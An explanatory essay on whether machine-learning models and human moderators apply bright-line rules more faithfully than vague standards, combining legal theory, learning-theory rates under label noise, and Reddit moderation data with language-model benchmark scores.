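# Are bright-line rules learned more faithfully than vague standards?

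## What separates a rule from a standard, and what counts as learning it faithfully?

Rules and standards are two ways of writing a norm. A bright-line rule depends on facts that people can check with little judgment, such as a number, a date or an item on a list. A vague standard uses an evaluative or open-ended word, such as "reasonable" or "harmful", and leaves the judgment to whoever applies it. Lawyers have long argued about when to use each. People who write norms for artificial intelligence now face the same choice. Online platforms use machine-learning models to decide which posts break their policies, and AI developers write policies on what their models may do. One would naturally expect models to come closer to human judgment on bright-line rules than on vague standards. Whether they do is an empirical question, but the answer depends heavily on how one defines a rule, learning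 and human judgment.

A forum that wants to keep out advertising could forbid posts with more than five links, or it could forbid "spammy" posts. The link limit is a threshold rule, meaning a bright-line rule that sets a cutoff on a measurable quantity, and anyone who can count can apply it. To apply "spammy", a moderator has to weigh the links against factors such as the tone, the poster's history, and whether the post answers the thread. But the link limit forbids a helpful reading list with nine links and allows a blatant sales pitch with one. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) similarly pairs a ban on driving above 25 miles per hour with a ban on driving at excessively high speeds in bad weather.

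The usual economic account comes from *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), which distinguishes the two by timing. The writer of a rule sets its content before anyone acts, while the writer of a standard leaves an adjudicator to supply the content afterwards. Rules therefore typically cost more to draft, but standards cost more to follow and enforce, since each person has to guess, and each adjudicator has to decide, what the standard requires in a given case. Sorting norms by whether they rely on checkable facts or evaluative words gives nearly the same result as sorting them by timing, because most of what a word like "spammy" covers is decided only when somebody reads the post.

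Detail is separate from the distinction between rules and standards, as Kaplow stressed again in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012). A forum's link rule would still be a rule whether it took one line or ten pages, with different cutoffs for new members and for image posts in the longer version.

*The Reasonableness Machine* (Sheppard, 2021) gives an example of how much work it takes to draft a rule. A legislator who wants fewer falls on snowy sidewalks drafts a rule that landowners must clear the snow after a snowfall or pay $400. The draft leaves unclear whether they must also remove the film of ice that a shovel leaves behind or the powder that the wind blows back, and when a snowfall has ended if the snow comes in waves a few hours apart. The legislator can try to settle these questions in advance, or can instead require sidewalks in "reasonable condition" and leave judges to settle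 them one dispute at a time. Over the years, the judges' answers may make the standard more like a rule.

The problem with "clear of snow" is a general one. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) imagined a rule against taking vehicles into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is debatable whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a penumbra of debatable cases, where someone has to make a decision that the word does not dictate. In the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* of his book *The Concept of Law*, he called this "open texture" and added that even a very general standard has plain cases. If the law requires a utility to charge a "fair rate", nobody needs a hearing to see that an extortionate price is unfair.

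On the forum, a post that repeats one advertisement forty times is spammy on anyone's reading, even though "spammy" is a vague standard. The rule about "more than five links" is more precise but still has borderline cases, such as a web address that nobody can click, the same link pasted six times, or a picture of a QR code that opens a shop. Careful people may differ on these cases. They lie near the norm's decision boundary, the dividing line between cases that count as violations and cases that do not.

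Hart's opening chapter, *Persistent Questions*, traces such doubts to two sources. Sometimes the doubtful case differs from the clear one only in degree, as with a man who has a few patches of hair and may or may not be bald. Sometimes the clear case has several features and the doubtful one lacks some of them, as with whether a flying boat is a vessel. A numerical cutoff of five links per post removes doubts about degree, because six is too many however similar the posts look, but it doesn't settle what counts as a link.

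The distinction between rules and standards is one of degree, and what matters in practice is how many of the cases that arise are doubtful. That depends on the mix of cases as well as the wording. Hart thought that officials would seldom meet the extreme rates, which left them with the hard cases in between. On a forum, by contrast, most of what moderators see may be blatant advertisements, and "spammy" may then be fairly easy to apply.

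A rule with an exact number still leaves some discretion. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) describes an experiment in which fifty-two programmers each wrote code to enforce simple speed limits. Given the same driving data, their programs issued significantly different numbers and types of citations. A programmer has to decide, for instance, whether a driver who exceeds the limit three times in a mile gets one ticket or three.

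Some lawyers go further and deny that bright-line rules are more predictable than standards. Raban (2010), in *The Fallacy of Legal Certainty*, argues that defenders of clear rules confuse two kinds of prediction. A lawyer who knows the facts can easily predict how a clear rule will apply, but the result may still surprise the people it governs. One of Raban's examples is a Michigan statute that bars policyholders from recovering losses incurred more than a year before they sue. An insurer corresponded with a claimant for two years before denying his claim. He sued, and the state's Supreme Court, citing the statute's clear wording, let him recover only losses from the year before the suit. The ruling in effect required people to sue before they knew they had a reason to. Raban thinks a vague standard can be more predictable for the people it governs, because words like "fair" or "negligent"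 reflect norms they already live by. Those norms combine many factors whose weight varies, and no list of checkable facts reproduces them.

Raban argues from court cases and offers no counts. He also concedes that rules are, by definition, more predictable for someone who applies the law to known facts. Moderators and models are in that position, since they apply a given norm to a post they can read. His argument therefore does little to weaken the expectation that two moderators will agree more often about links than about spamminess. It has more force when the rule's results are compared with what ordinary users would have said without reading the policy. Most of them would call the nine-link reading list harmless, but a model that applies the link rule perfectly will flag it.

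### How a model comes by a norm

People say that a model has "learned" a policy when any of three quite different things has happened.

The oldest method is training on labelled examples. Developers collect posts, ask raters to label each one as a violation or not, and adjust the model until its outputs match the labels. The model never needs to see the wording of the norm, but it inherits any label noise, meaning labels that differ from the verdict the norm is taken to require.

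A model can also read the norm in its prompt, the text it receives at the moment of use. For example, a policy-conditioned classifier takes a written policy and a piece of content and returns a verdict on whether the content breaks the policy. If the forum changes "five" to "eight", the verdicts can change at once without any change to the model itself.

Developers can also train a model to follow whatever policy they give it. They show it many policies and many cases, hoping it will learn to apply policies it wasn't trained on. This teaches the model a general skill at applying written norms without teaching it any particular norm.

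Only training on labelled examples counts as learning the norm itself, meaning a lasting change in the model that tracks that norm. *The Concept of Law* gives an everyday example of the contrast in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*. One father tells his son that every man and boy must take off his hat on entering a church. Another father takes off his own hat and says that this is the right way to behave. The boy who has only the demonstration must work out what to copy, including whether it matters which hand removes the hat, how fast it is removed, or that it goes under the seat.

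A model that learns from labels is in the position of that boy. It has to infer from the labels alone that only the number of links matters, even though length, topic and brand names may all correlate with it in the training posts. A model that reads the rule is told the relevant feature, and its most likely mistake is to miscount. Evidence about one of these models may not apply to the other. With a vague standard, the model that learns from labels may even have the advantage, because labels can convey a forum's own sense of "spammy" that its written policy never spells out, while a model that reads only the word relies on the sense it learned from its general training text.

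Nay regards that general sense as an asset where the word has a rich legal history. Courts have judged the conduct of many fiduciaries, such as trustees and investment advisers, whom the law obliges to act in someone else's interest. An instruction to "act like a fiduciary" draws on all those judgments. For people, rules take a lot of work to make and little to use. Nay argues that with AI this is true of standards instead, because a standard is hard to instil by machine learning but easy to deploy afterwards, since it extends to situations that nobody listed.

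Nay also tested language models on thousands of labels built from US court opinions. A model from 2020 scored 27%, worse than random, and the latest OpenAI model in January 2023 scored 78%. These figures are now out of date, and without a matching test on a bright-line rule, they could not have shown which kind of norm the models handled better. Sheppard, by contrast, hypothesises that bright-line rules will be the easiest to automate, but he means translating legal language into computer code, which differs from all three routes.

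### Faithful to whom

The model–human gap is how often a model's verdict differs from the human verdict it is compared with. The gap means little unless the reader knows whose verdict that was.

Faithful learning can be measured against the text of the norm. The text of the link rule almost determines the answer, so a checker can count the links and show that a rater was wrong. The word "spammy" determines the answer only in clear cases. A single rater's label is the easiest substitute to collect, but it reflects that person's mistakes and tastes. Using the majority label from several raters removes most mistakes, but it records a three-to-two split and a unanimous vote as the same label.

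An expert, such as the policy's author or a court, can and sometimes should overrule the majority. Rane points out that the "reasonable person" of American law is not the average person. A reasonable person would not text while driving, even though the average person occasionally may. If a standard has this kind of meaning, most raters can be wrong about it.

The last candidate is the full spread of raters' judgments. If 60% of raters call a post spammy, a model faithful to that spread should put the chance of a violation at 60%. In learning theory, this chance is called the label probability.

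Studies often use one of two other measures instead of the raw gap. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the share of a model's flags that are right with the share of violations it finds, and is low if either share is low. Cohen's kappa measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce, given how often each says "violation"; 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

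An invented example shows how much measured faithfulness depends on the reference point. Many raters judge the same 1,000 posts, once under the link rule and once under "spammy". Under the link rule, every rater gives the majority label 98% of the time. Under "spammy", every rater does so 95% of the time on 700 fairly clear posts but only 60% of the time on the 300 borderline ones. Raters depart from the majority independently of one another. The model being evaluated always gives the majority label.

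| | "More than five links" | "Spammy" |
|---|---|---|
| Model differs from the majority | 0% | 0% |
| Model differs from a single rater | 2% | 15.5% |
| Two raters agree with each other | about 96% | about 79% |

The 15.5% comes from 5% of 700 posts plus 40% of 300 posts, or 35 + 120 = 155 of 1,000. Two raters agree when both give the majority label or both depart from it. The probability of agreement is about 0.96 for the link rule (0.98² + 0.02²). For "spammy", it is 0.905 on the plain posts and 0.52 on the borderline ones, for a weighted average of about 0.79.

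The model matches the majority on every post under both the rule and the standard. Measured against single raters, however, it looks almost eight times worse at the standard, and the whole difference comes from disagreement among people. A raw gap therefore partly reflects disagreement among raters. Interpreting it also requires knowing the human–human agreement, which is how often two people who apply the same norm to the same case reach the same verdict.

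Comparing a model with single raters can also hide its real mistakes. Suppose the model departs from the majority on 50 posts under each norm, and all 50 under "spammy" are borderline. Its disagreements with a single rater rise from 20 to 68 under the link rule, but only from 155 to 165 under "spammy", because 40% of raters make the same mistake on a borderline post.

### Why real norms are hard to compare

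In the example, the posts stay the same and only the norm changes. Real platforms and legal codes usually have a rule on one subject and a standard on another, and *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* offers a possible explanation. Lawmakers can regulate by rule where one easily identified fact nearly always outweighs the surrounding circumstances, as with killing, Hart's crudest example. They fall back on a standard where the circumstances matter in combination, as when a court asks whether someone took due care. Real rules will therefore tend to cover simpler subjects, and a smaller gap on the rules may be due more to the subject than to the wording.

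Violations may also be more common under one norm than under the other, which affects both F1 and kappa. Suppose a model makes 20 mistakes on 1,000 posts, ten missed violations and ten false alarms. Its F1 score is 0.98 if 500 of the posts are violations, but 0.80 if only 50 are. If two raters each flag 5% of posts under the link rule and agree on 96% of all posts, their kappa is just under 0.6. It is also just under 0.6 if they each flag half of the posts under "spammy" and agree on only 79%. Someone who looked only at kappa would conclude that people find the two norms equally clear.

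Exceptions also complicate the comparison. The rule against killing allows for self-defence and other justifications, but Hart notes that these are few and can be identified in fairly simple terms. A link rule with exemptions for moderators, academic references and the forum's marketplace is still a bright-line rule, but a model must learn four things correctly instead of one. A test that compares such a rule with a one-word standard varies both the amount of detail and the kind of norm, two properties that Kaplow carefully distinguishes.

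The model may also lack the fact that decides the case. A ban on accounts held by children under thirteen is a very clear bright-line rule, and staff who can look up a verified date of birth will agree almost perfectly on how to apply it. A model given only the text of a post has to guess the account holder's age from the spelling and subject, so it will often differ from the staff, however well it has learned the rule.

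## What does learning theory predict for sharp and blurred boundaries?

Statistical learning theory studies how many labelled examples a procedure needs before its classifications come close to the best achievable. It applies most directly to models that learn a norm from labels alone. For these models, it gives some support to the expectation that bright-line rules are easier to learn, because a sharp boundary takes fewer labels to locate than a blurred one. This holds only if the model's input includes the fact that decides the case and the training method can find the rule.

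Let x be everything the model sees of a post, and let η(x) be the label probability, the chance that a randomly chosen rater calls the post a violation. The best possible classifier, called the Bayes classifier, flags a post whenever η(x) exceeds one half, so its label always matches the majority's. If 60% of raters would call a post spammy, the Bayes classifier flags it, and its label is still different from the one the other 40% would give.

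Excess risk measures how much more often a classifier disagrees with raters than the best possible classifier would. On the 60% post, the wrong verdict disagrees with 60% of raters instead of 40%, an excess of 0.2. In general, the excess from a wrong verdict is |2η(x) − 1|, which is 0.02 on a post that splits raters 51 to 49 and 1 on a post where they are unanimous. Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, write the excess risk as the average of this excess over all cases, with zero wherever the classifier matches the best one.

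### How noise near one half slows learning

Labels are noise-free when all raters agree on every post, so that η is always 0 or 1. A link limit comes close to this if the raters count carefully.

Suppose instead that the raters are careless and each gives the wrong verdict on one post in four, at random. Then η is 0.25 on every post that the rule allows and 0.75 on every post that it forbids. This is an example of Massart noise, in which η stays at least a fixed distance from one half. Massart and Nédélec (2006), in *Risk bounds for statistical learning*, write the condition as |2η(x) − 1| ≥ h for every x. For the careless raters, h is 0.5.

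Under a vague standard, posts usually range gradually from ones that nobody would flag to ones that everybody would, and some in between split the raters evenly, so Massart's condition fails. Tsybakov noise allows evenly split posts as long as they are rare. The share of posts with η within t of one half must be at most C·t^α for every positive t, where C is a constant and α is the margin exponent. Making this band around one half ten times narrower cuts the permitted share by a factor of ten if α is 1 and by a factor of a hundred if α is 2. Setting α to 0 imposes no condition, and letting it grow without limit leads back to Massart noise. Huang, Salgia and Zhao (2019) explain in *Disagreement-based Active Learning in Online Settings* that η jumps across one half under Massart noise, while Tsybakov noise lets it pass through one half continuously.

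Tsybakov's condition limits how common closely split votes can be, regardless of how near the cases are to the decision boundary. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2020) uses a stricter version, in which a label's chance of being right falls towards one half as a case approaches the boundary. Whether real labels are noisiest near the boundary is an empirical question.

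The speed of learning also depends on how many different boundaries the learner has to choose among. Tsybakov (2004), in *Optimal Aggregation of Classifiers in Statistical Learning*, showed that the achievable rates depend on both this complexity and the margin. A standard measure of complexity is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of cases that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. Link limits have VC dimension 1, because a single post can be flagged or allowed depending on the limit, but two posts can't be labeled in every possible way. For example, no limit flags a post with three links and allows one with eight.

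If a class has VC dimension V and contains the best classifier, the excess risk achievable with n labelled examples is as follows, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

| Labels | Condition on η | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-free | always 0 or 1 | V/n |
| Massart noise | \|2η − 1\| ≥ h | V/(nh), once n is larger than V/h² |
| Tsybakov noise | share within t of one half ≤ C·t^α | (V/n)^((1+α)/(2+α)) |
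| Any noise | none | (V/n)^(1/2) |

Massart and Nédélec give every rate in the table except the one for Tsybakov noise, and they prove that no method can guarantee substantially better rates. For Tsybakov noise, the best known guarantee exceeded the known lower limit by a logarithmic factor for about twenty years. *Optimal Learning under Tsybakov Noise* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) closed the gap with an algorithm that divides the cases into regions by how noisy their labels are and controls the error in each region. The table uses Audibert and Tsybakov's definition of α. Hanneke and colleagues' α equals α/(1+α) in the table's notation, so their exponent, 1/(2−α), is the same as the one shown.

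When α is 1, the exponent is 2/3, so cutting the excess risk by a factor of ten takes about 32 times as many labels. It takes ten times as many when the labels are noise-free and a hundred times as many in the worst case.

Noise slows learning mainly when it pushes η close to one half. When the careless raters get a quarter of their verdicts wrong, even the best classifier disagrees with a quarter of the labels. The excess risk still falls in proportion to 1/n, as it does with perfect labels, but with a larger constant. Massart and Nédélec use this example to show that earlier bounds, which depended on the total amount of noise, were too pessimistic.

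### A cutoff on a scale from 0 to 1

The rates are easiest to understand for a single cutoff. Suppose posts differ only in x, the share of their text that is advertising, and every share from 0 to 1 is equally common. One forum forbids posts that are more than half advertising. Another forbids "spammy" posts, and the chance that a rater there calls a post spammy equals its advertising share, so η(x) = x. For both forums, the best classifier flags posts that are more than half advertising. On each forum, a learner receives 1,000 labelled posts and picks the cutoff with the fewest training errors.

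If the raters apply the half-advertising rule without mistakes, the true cutoff must lie between the highest share they allowed and the lowest share they flagged. A thousand posts lie about 0.001 apart on average, so the learned cutoff is off by about 0.001, or order 1/n for n posts. The learner gets every post between the learned and true cutoffs wrong, and each wrong verdict contradicts all the raters, so the excess risk is also about 0.001. Nokleby and Beirami (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Bayes Risk Lower Bounds for Realizable Models*, analyse the same problem with the true cutoff placed at random and find that the average error of a learned cutoff cannot shrink faster than 1/n. A link limit is easier to learn because links come in whole numbers, so one post with five links and one with six can fix the limit exactly.

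The learner on the "spammy" forum has much more trouble telling the correct cutoff of 0.5 from a cutoff of 0.6. The two cutoffs give different verdicts on about 100 of the 1,000 posts, and raters flag about 55% of those. The cutoff at 0.6 therefore makes about 55 training errors on them, against 45 for the cutoff at 0.5. But this difference varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 10, as large as the expected difference itself. In roughly one sample in six, the cutoff at 0.6 will look at least as good as the one at 0.5.

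Mohammadi and van de Geer (2005), in *Asymptotics in Empirical Risk Minimization*, derive the general rate by balancing the same two quantities. Moving the cutoff by a distance d adds about n·d² expected training errors, while chance variation is about √(n·d). The two are equal when d is n^(−1/3), which is 0.1 for 1,000 posts. Within that distance, the learner cannot reliably tell a good cutoff from a bad one by its training errors. The excess risk is therefore d², or n^(−2/3). At d = 0.1, the learner gives the wrong verdict on a tenth of the posts, but each wrong verdict adds only 0.1 expected errors on average, so the excess risk is 0.01.

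The careless raters fall in between, but much closer to the careful ones. When they apply the half-advertising rule and get a quarter of their verdicts wrong, moving the cutoff by d adds about n·d/2 expected errors. This increase is larger than the chance variation once d exceeds about 4/n, or 0.004.

| With 1,000 labelled posts | Half-advertising rule, careful raters | Half-advertising rule, careless raters | "Spammy" |
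|---|---|---|---|
| Best classifier differs from a single rater | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Learned cutoff is off by about | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.1 |
| Learned classifier differs from the majority | 0.1% | 0.4% | 10% |
| Excess risk | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% |

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, and typical errors are somewhat smaller. The careless raters and the "spammy" raters depart from the best classifier equally often, but the learned cutoff is 25 times further off with the "spammy" raters. The careless raters spread their mistakes over all posts, so a clear majority of their labels still match the best classifier on each side of the cutoff. The "spammy" raters disagree most about posts near the cutoff, which are the ones the learner needs to locate it.

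A blurred boundary is therefore harder to locate, but misplacing it adds less error, because raters were nearly split on the posts that end up on the wrong side. The added error is smaller only when the classifier is compared with single raters. Compared with the majority verdict, or with a policy author who is sure the line belongs at 0.5, the "spammy" classifier is wrong on 10% of posts.

A model can have low excess risk without having learned anything. Nokleby and Beirami point out that when labels are so noisy that each is nearly a coin toss, random guessing has almost no excess risk. If raters side with the norm only 51% of the time, for instance, random guessing is just one percentage point less accurate than the best classifier.

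The cutoff error grows if η flattens out near one half, so that raters are nearly split over a wide range of posts. The error is of order n^(−α/(2+α)). When α is one half, this is n^(−1/5), so 1,000 posts leave the cutoff uncertain by about a quarter of the scale, though the excess risk is still only about 0.016.

### What better methods can recover

The n^(−1/3) rate comes from counting training errors, a method that learns almost nothing about the cutoff from posts far from it. If η is known in advance to be a straight line, the learner can fit a line to all 1,000 posts and place the cutoff where the line crosses one half. The cutoff error then falls to order n^(−1/2), or about 0.03, and the excess risk to order 1/n, the same as for a rule with perfect labels. This follows from a lemma of Audibert and Tsybakov, who also show that the excess risk of methods of this kind can fall faster than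 1/n when α is greater than 1. But if η is not a straight line, the fitted line may cross one half in the wrong place, however many posts are used to fit it.

Estimating η without knowing its shape takes far more labels when many features matter. Without a margin condition, the worst-case excess risk is of order n^(−β/(2β+d)), where d is now the number of features and β measures how smooth η is. If β is 1, a single feature gives n^(−1/3), so halving the bound takes eight times as many labels. Ten features give n^(−1/12), so halving it takes about 4,000 times as many. Vague standards tend to have this problem, because judging whether a post is spammy means weighing tone, history and context together. A link limit depends on one feature, although a learner that has only the labels must first find out which one.

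Sharp boundaries have another advantage if the learner can choose which posts raters label. With noise-free labels, it can get a label for a post at 0.5, then for one at the midpoint of the half that contains the cutoff, and keep halving the interval this way. Ten labels locate the cutoff to within 0.001, whereas random sampling needs about a thousand.

Huang and colleagues study a stream of cases, as in spam filtering, where an algorithm must either request a label for each case or decide the case itself. Over the whole stream, their algorithm makes on average less than half an error more than the best classifier. For a stream of T cases, the number of labels it needs grows as T^(2/(2+α)), apart from logarithmic factors. With α at 1, a million posts require on the order of 10,000 labels. Under Massart noise, the number grows only with the square of the logarithm of T. However, Hopkins and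 colleagues recount that choosing which cases to label saves no labels in the worst case when the boundary is a straight line, even if cases have just two features, unless the learner can make further assumptions or ask raters to compare cases.

### Why sharpness is not enough

All these rates assume that the learner can find the classifier with the fewest training errors, but neural networks usually cannot do this for some exact norms. Suppose a moderation form has fifty yes/no boxes, and a policy forbids a post if an odd number of the boxes on a hidden list are ticked. The learner sees only completed forms and their verdicts. This policy is a parity function. Its labels are noise-free, and the class of all such policies has a VC dimension of only fifty. Each form gives one equation about which boxes are on the list, so slightly more than fifty random forms are usually enough to identify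 the list, and a computer can solve the equations almost instantly.

Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which changes the network in many small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the average error. This works when a partly correct rule is right more often than chance. Under parity, a rule that omits a single box from the list is right exactly half the time on random forms, the same as a coin toss. The wrong lists, of which there are about 2^50, are therefore all equally inaccurate. A network can represent parity, and gradient descent can find it when the list has only two or three boxes, but training becomes impractical with long lists. No forum would adopt such a policy, but it shows that precision alone does not make a norm easy to learn.

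Networks trained by gradient descent also tend to fit smooth, slowly varying patterns before abrupt or rapidly alternating ones, a tendency called spectral bias. This matters little for a rule with a single cutoff, since a smooth curve that crosses 0.5 at the cutoff gives the right verdict on both sides. But suppose a forum allows advertisements only on the first day of each month. As a function of the date, the correct verdict switches 24 times a year. A smooth approximation stays close to the yearly average and so bans advertisements every day, which is right on about 97% of days but wrong on every day when they are allowed. Developers can largely solve this problem by giving the network the day of the month as a separate input. How easily a network learns a sharp rule therefore depends partly on how its inputs represent the relevant fact.

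Exceptions also make a rule harder to learn because each one adds to what the learner must find. Suppose a forum forbids posts with more than five links but exempts directories, which it defines as posts with more than thirty. The verdict changes twice as the number of links increases. Mohammadi and van de Geer consider a learner that can place only one cutoff when the verdict changes twice. As its data grow, it settles on the best single cutoff, which is the wrong rule. In the forum example, it flags everything above five links if forbidden posts outnumber exempt ones, and nothing if exempt posts outnumber forbidden ones. A learner that can place two cutoffs avoids this failure, but it has twice the VC dimension and so needs roughly twice as many labels for the same accuracy.

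Rare exceptions are harder to learn than this calculation implies. If an exemption for academic references applies to one post in 500, a random training set of 1,000 posts will contain about two examples of it, and about one set in seven will contain none. A model that misses the exemption loses 0.2 percentage points of overall accuracy, well within the error the rates allow, but it wrongly flags every post the exemption was meant to protect.

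A sharp rule may also depend on a fact missing from x, such as age in the ban on account holders under thirteen. If 70% of the people who write a certain kind of post about their homework are under thirteen, then η is 0.7 for those posts. The best possible classifier flags them all and is wrong about 30% of them. More labels will not help, because the missing fact acts as noise. The boundary is therefore blurred even though the rule is a bright line. Whether the conditions of Massart and Tsybakov hold depends on both the norm and the evidence available for applying it. Even a vague standard can have a fairly sharp boundary if most of the cases that arise are blatant.

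Finally, the labels may be wrong in a consistent direction. If mistakes are random and each label is more likely right than wrong, a learner can recover the correct verdict from enough data. But suppose a policy limits links and counts the same link pasted six times as one, while most raters count it as six. The majority label on those posts is then wrong, even though the limit is precise. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Label Noise* that a larger training set does not remove this kind of error. If 4% of posts are affected, a learner that fits the labels will end up wrong on all of them. Even a learner given a list of the affected posts, but not their correct verdicts, could only guess, and would be wrong on about 2% of all posts.

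### Pretrained language models

These results describe a learner that starts with a set of candidate boundaries and no preference among them. A language model has already been trained on a vast amount of text before it gets its first moderation label. Its VC dimension is also so large that the rates in the table guarantee very little at realistic sample sizes. Yet large models do learn from modest training sets. Nokleby and Beirami note that models that fit their training data perfectly often perform better on new data than classical results based on VC dimension predict. The theory's distinction between sharp and blurred boundaries may well apply to such models even though its numerical rates do not.

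Pretraining could help with either kind of norm. General text contains many uses of "spam" and "spammy", so a model may begin with a boundary close to the one that a forum's raters have in mind. A model cannot learn from general text that a particular forum allows five links rather than eight, but it probably treats the number of links as a natural thing to count, so a few labelled posts on either side of the limit might be enough. How many labels each norm would need depends on the model's starting point, which none of these theorems describes.

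The rates also assume that new cases come from the same source as the training examples. If spammers change their methods, a classifier that learned "spammy" from last year's posts may fail on posts unlike any it has seen. A classifier that learned the exact link limit will still apply it correctly, but one that learned some correlate of having many links will not. The standard theory does not predict which of these a network will learn, since both may fit the training labels equally well.

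Learning theory applies even less to a model that reads the policy in its prompt. Given the words "no more than five links", the model has no cutoff to estimate, and its sample size is effectively zero. It only has to count the links correctly. Parity also becomes a counting task. Once the prompt names the boxes on the list, the model only has to count the ticks, and it can write out a running total as it goes.

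If the model is given only the word "spammy", it has to draw a boundary from its general training. Suppose it flags posts with an advertising share above 0.6, while most of the forum's raters flag those above 0.5. The model would then disagree with the majority on 10% of posts, about as many as a learner that started with no knowledge of spam and saw 1,000 labels. The model's error comes from its sense of the word, not from a shortage of data like the learner's, and it will remain until the forum supplies examples or explains what it means by "spammy".

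## Do moderators and classifiers agree more on clear-cut categories?

In Facebook's early years, moderators learned little more than to take a post down if it made them feel bad. When Dave Willner joined the moderation team, the written guidance was about a page long and listed things to delete, such as Hitler and naked people, without explaining why. Early drafts of a replacement told moderators to remove anything mean, racist or bullying. Willner decided that these words required value judgments, and that forty college students told to delete all racist speech would not agree on what was racist. He later said that you can tell people to delete photos of orange hats, but not photos of ugly clothes. In 2009 he wrote most of a rulebook of about 15,000 words, meant to lead every moderator to the same verdict on a given post.

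The company also had practical reasons for the change. Its users, once mostly American college students, were becoming more diverse, and it had begun to outsource moderation to reviewers in other countries. YouTube made a similar change. Its moderators had one page of bullet points in 2006, which grew into a six-page booklet within months and eventually into a long list of rules and exceptions.

Some standards were easier to turn into rules than others. Facebook's moderators treated a threat of violence as credible, and removed it, if the post specified any three of a time, a place, a method and a target. This takes less judgment than deciding what is credible, but a post that specifies only a target and a method stays up. Racial slurs were harder to write a rule for, because much depends on who uses the word and why.

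Facebook's managers expected detailed rules to make reviewers agree more often, but they based this expectation on experience, not measurement. Reddit's moderation logs allow a partial test of it.

### Which decisions moderators dispute

*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) studied five years of moderation logs from 24 Reddit communities. In these logs, 783 people and 67 bots made 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove about 3.7 million comments. A case is one comment and every decision on it, and it is disputed if at least two moderators took contrasting actions, such as removing the comment and restoring it. The study treats the last action as the correct verdict because it is the one that stood. When one person reversed another, the person who did so had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average, which slightly supports this choice.

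Disputed cases account for 13.54% of all actions but at most about 8% of comments. Every disputed case contains at least two actions, while most other cases contain only one, so the 578,251 actions in disputed cases cover at most about 289,000 comments. The paper describes the 13.54% as one in seven cases, which overstates how common disputes are.

Moderators gave usable reasons for 594,000 comments. The researchers grouped the reasons by wording, sorted the groups by hand into types of rule, and excluded comments that moderators had reviewed only as part of a whole thread. Trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases but 5% of undisputed ones. Brigading (users of one community descending on another to disrupt it) and doxxing (publishing someone's private information) were also more common among disputed cases. Format rules, link rules and spam made up a larger share of undisputed cases,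 and format rules alone accounted for almost 11% of them.

Most of this fits the expectation that people agree more on bright-line rules. Anyone can check the length of a title, but a moderator has to judge whether someone is being sincere to identify a troll. But if 8% of all cases are disputed, these shares imply that only about 15% of trolling cases are, so most decisions about trolling are undisputed too.

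Doxxing and spam fit the pattern less well. A ban on posting personal information is fairly close to a bright-line rule, yet moderators often disagree about how to apply it. In one disputed comment, a user complained that moderators were deleting comments that hadn't doxxed anyone. Decisions about spam cause few disputes, even though the word is vague. Much spam may be blatant, and Alipour and colleagues suggest that most communities have accurate filters for it, based on style, formatting and links to known spam sites.

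Undisputed cases are also weak evidence of agreement, because a second moderator may never have looked at the comment. In political communities, filters removed comments for containing words such as "idiot", including one whose writer was only calling themselves an idiot for scrolling through comments. Moderators there rarely reversed such removals, which may mean that they agreed with them or that they didn't check. To measure agreement between people, researchers would need two people to judge the same comments independently, whether or not anyone had complained.

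### How well models predict the final decision

Alipour and colleagues also asked whether the text of disputed comments makes them harder to judge. They used pointwise V-information (PVI), which measures how much reading a comment helps a given type of model predict the final decision. For a comment x with final decision y,

PVI = log₂ p(y | x) − log₂ p(y).

Here p(y | x) is the probability that a trained classifier assigns to the actual decision given the comment, and p(y) is how common that decision is in the training data. Half of the 24,000 sampled cases ended in removal, so p(y) is about 0.5. If the classifier gives the actual decision a probability of 90%, the PVI is about 0.85. At 50% it is zero, because the comment hasn't improved the prediction, and at 10% it is about −2.3. One comment that moderators argued over and finally removed begins "Glad to see we're on our way back up!"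 Its PVI was −2.4, which means the classifier gave removal a probability of only about 9%.

Comments that people disagreed about had lower PVI than those with undisputed human decisions, across almost the whole range from hardest to easiest. The paper calls the disputed cases intrinsically difficult, but the classifier saw only the comment. A moderator can also see the thread and the user's history, which may make brigading obvious. The low scores may therefore reflect missing facts as much as vague norms.

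The researchers then showed six language models each comment with the subreddit's name, description and rules, and asked whether to approve or remove it. They scored the answers by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for approvals and removals. Random guessing scores about 0.5 if approvals and removals are equally common.

| Model | Undisputed, people only | Disputed, people only | Disputed, with a bot | Undisputed, with a bot |
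|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Llama 8B | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.39 |

Every model did worse on disputes between people than on undisputed decisions that involved only people. Llama 70B, the best overall, fell from 0.61, already a poor score, to 0.51, barely better than chance. These are small or mid-sized models, and stronger ones might do better, but they would still need to see the thread to recognize a brigade.

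The drop doesn't show that models are worse than people at hard cases, because selecting cases that people disagreed about guarantees low human agreement too. If a dispute consists of one removal and one approval, the moderator who acted first always disagrees with the final decision, and would score zero if scored like the models. The experiment does show that the final decision in these disputes is hard to predict from the comment and the rules.

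### Exact filters that people overrule

The most exact rules on Reddit are the keyword filters that moderators write for AutoModerator, a bot that removes comments containing listed words or patterns. Yet people often reverse these removals. One community banned discussion of transgender topics and put "tren" on its list, so the bot removed a comment containing "entrenched". Elsewhere, a racism filter caught "europoor" in a comment whose writer was describing themselves and joking about keeping some body fat until spring.

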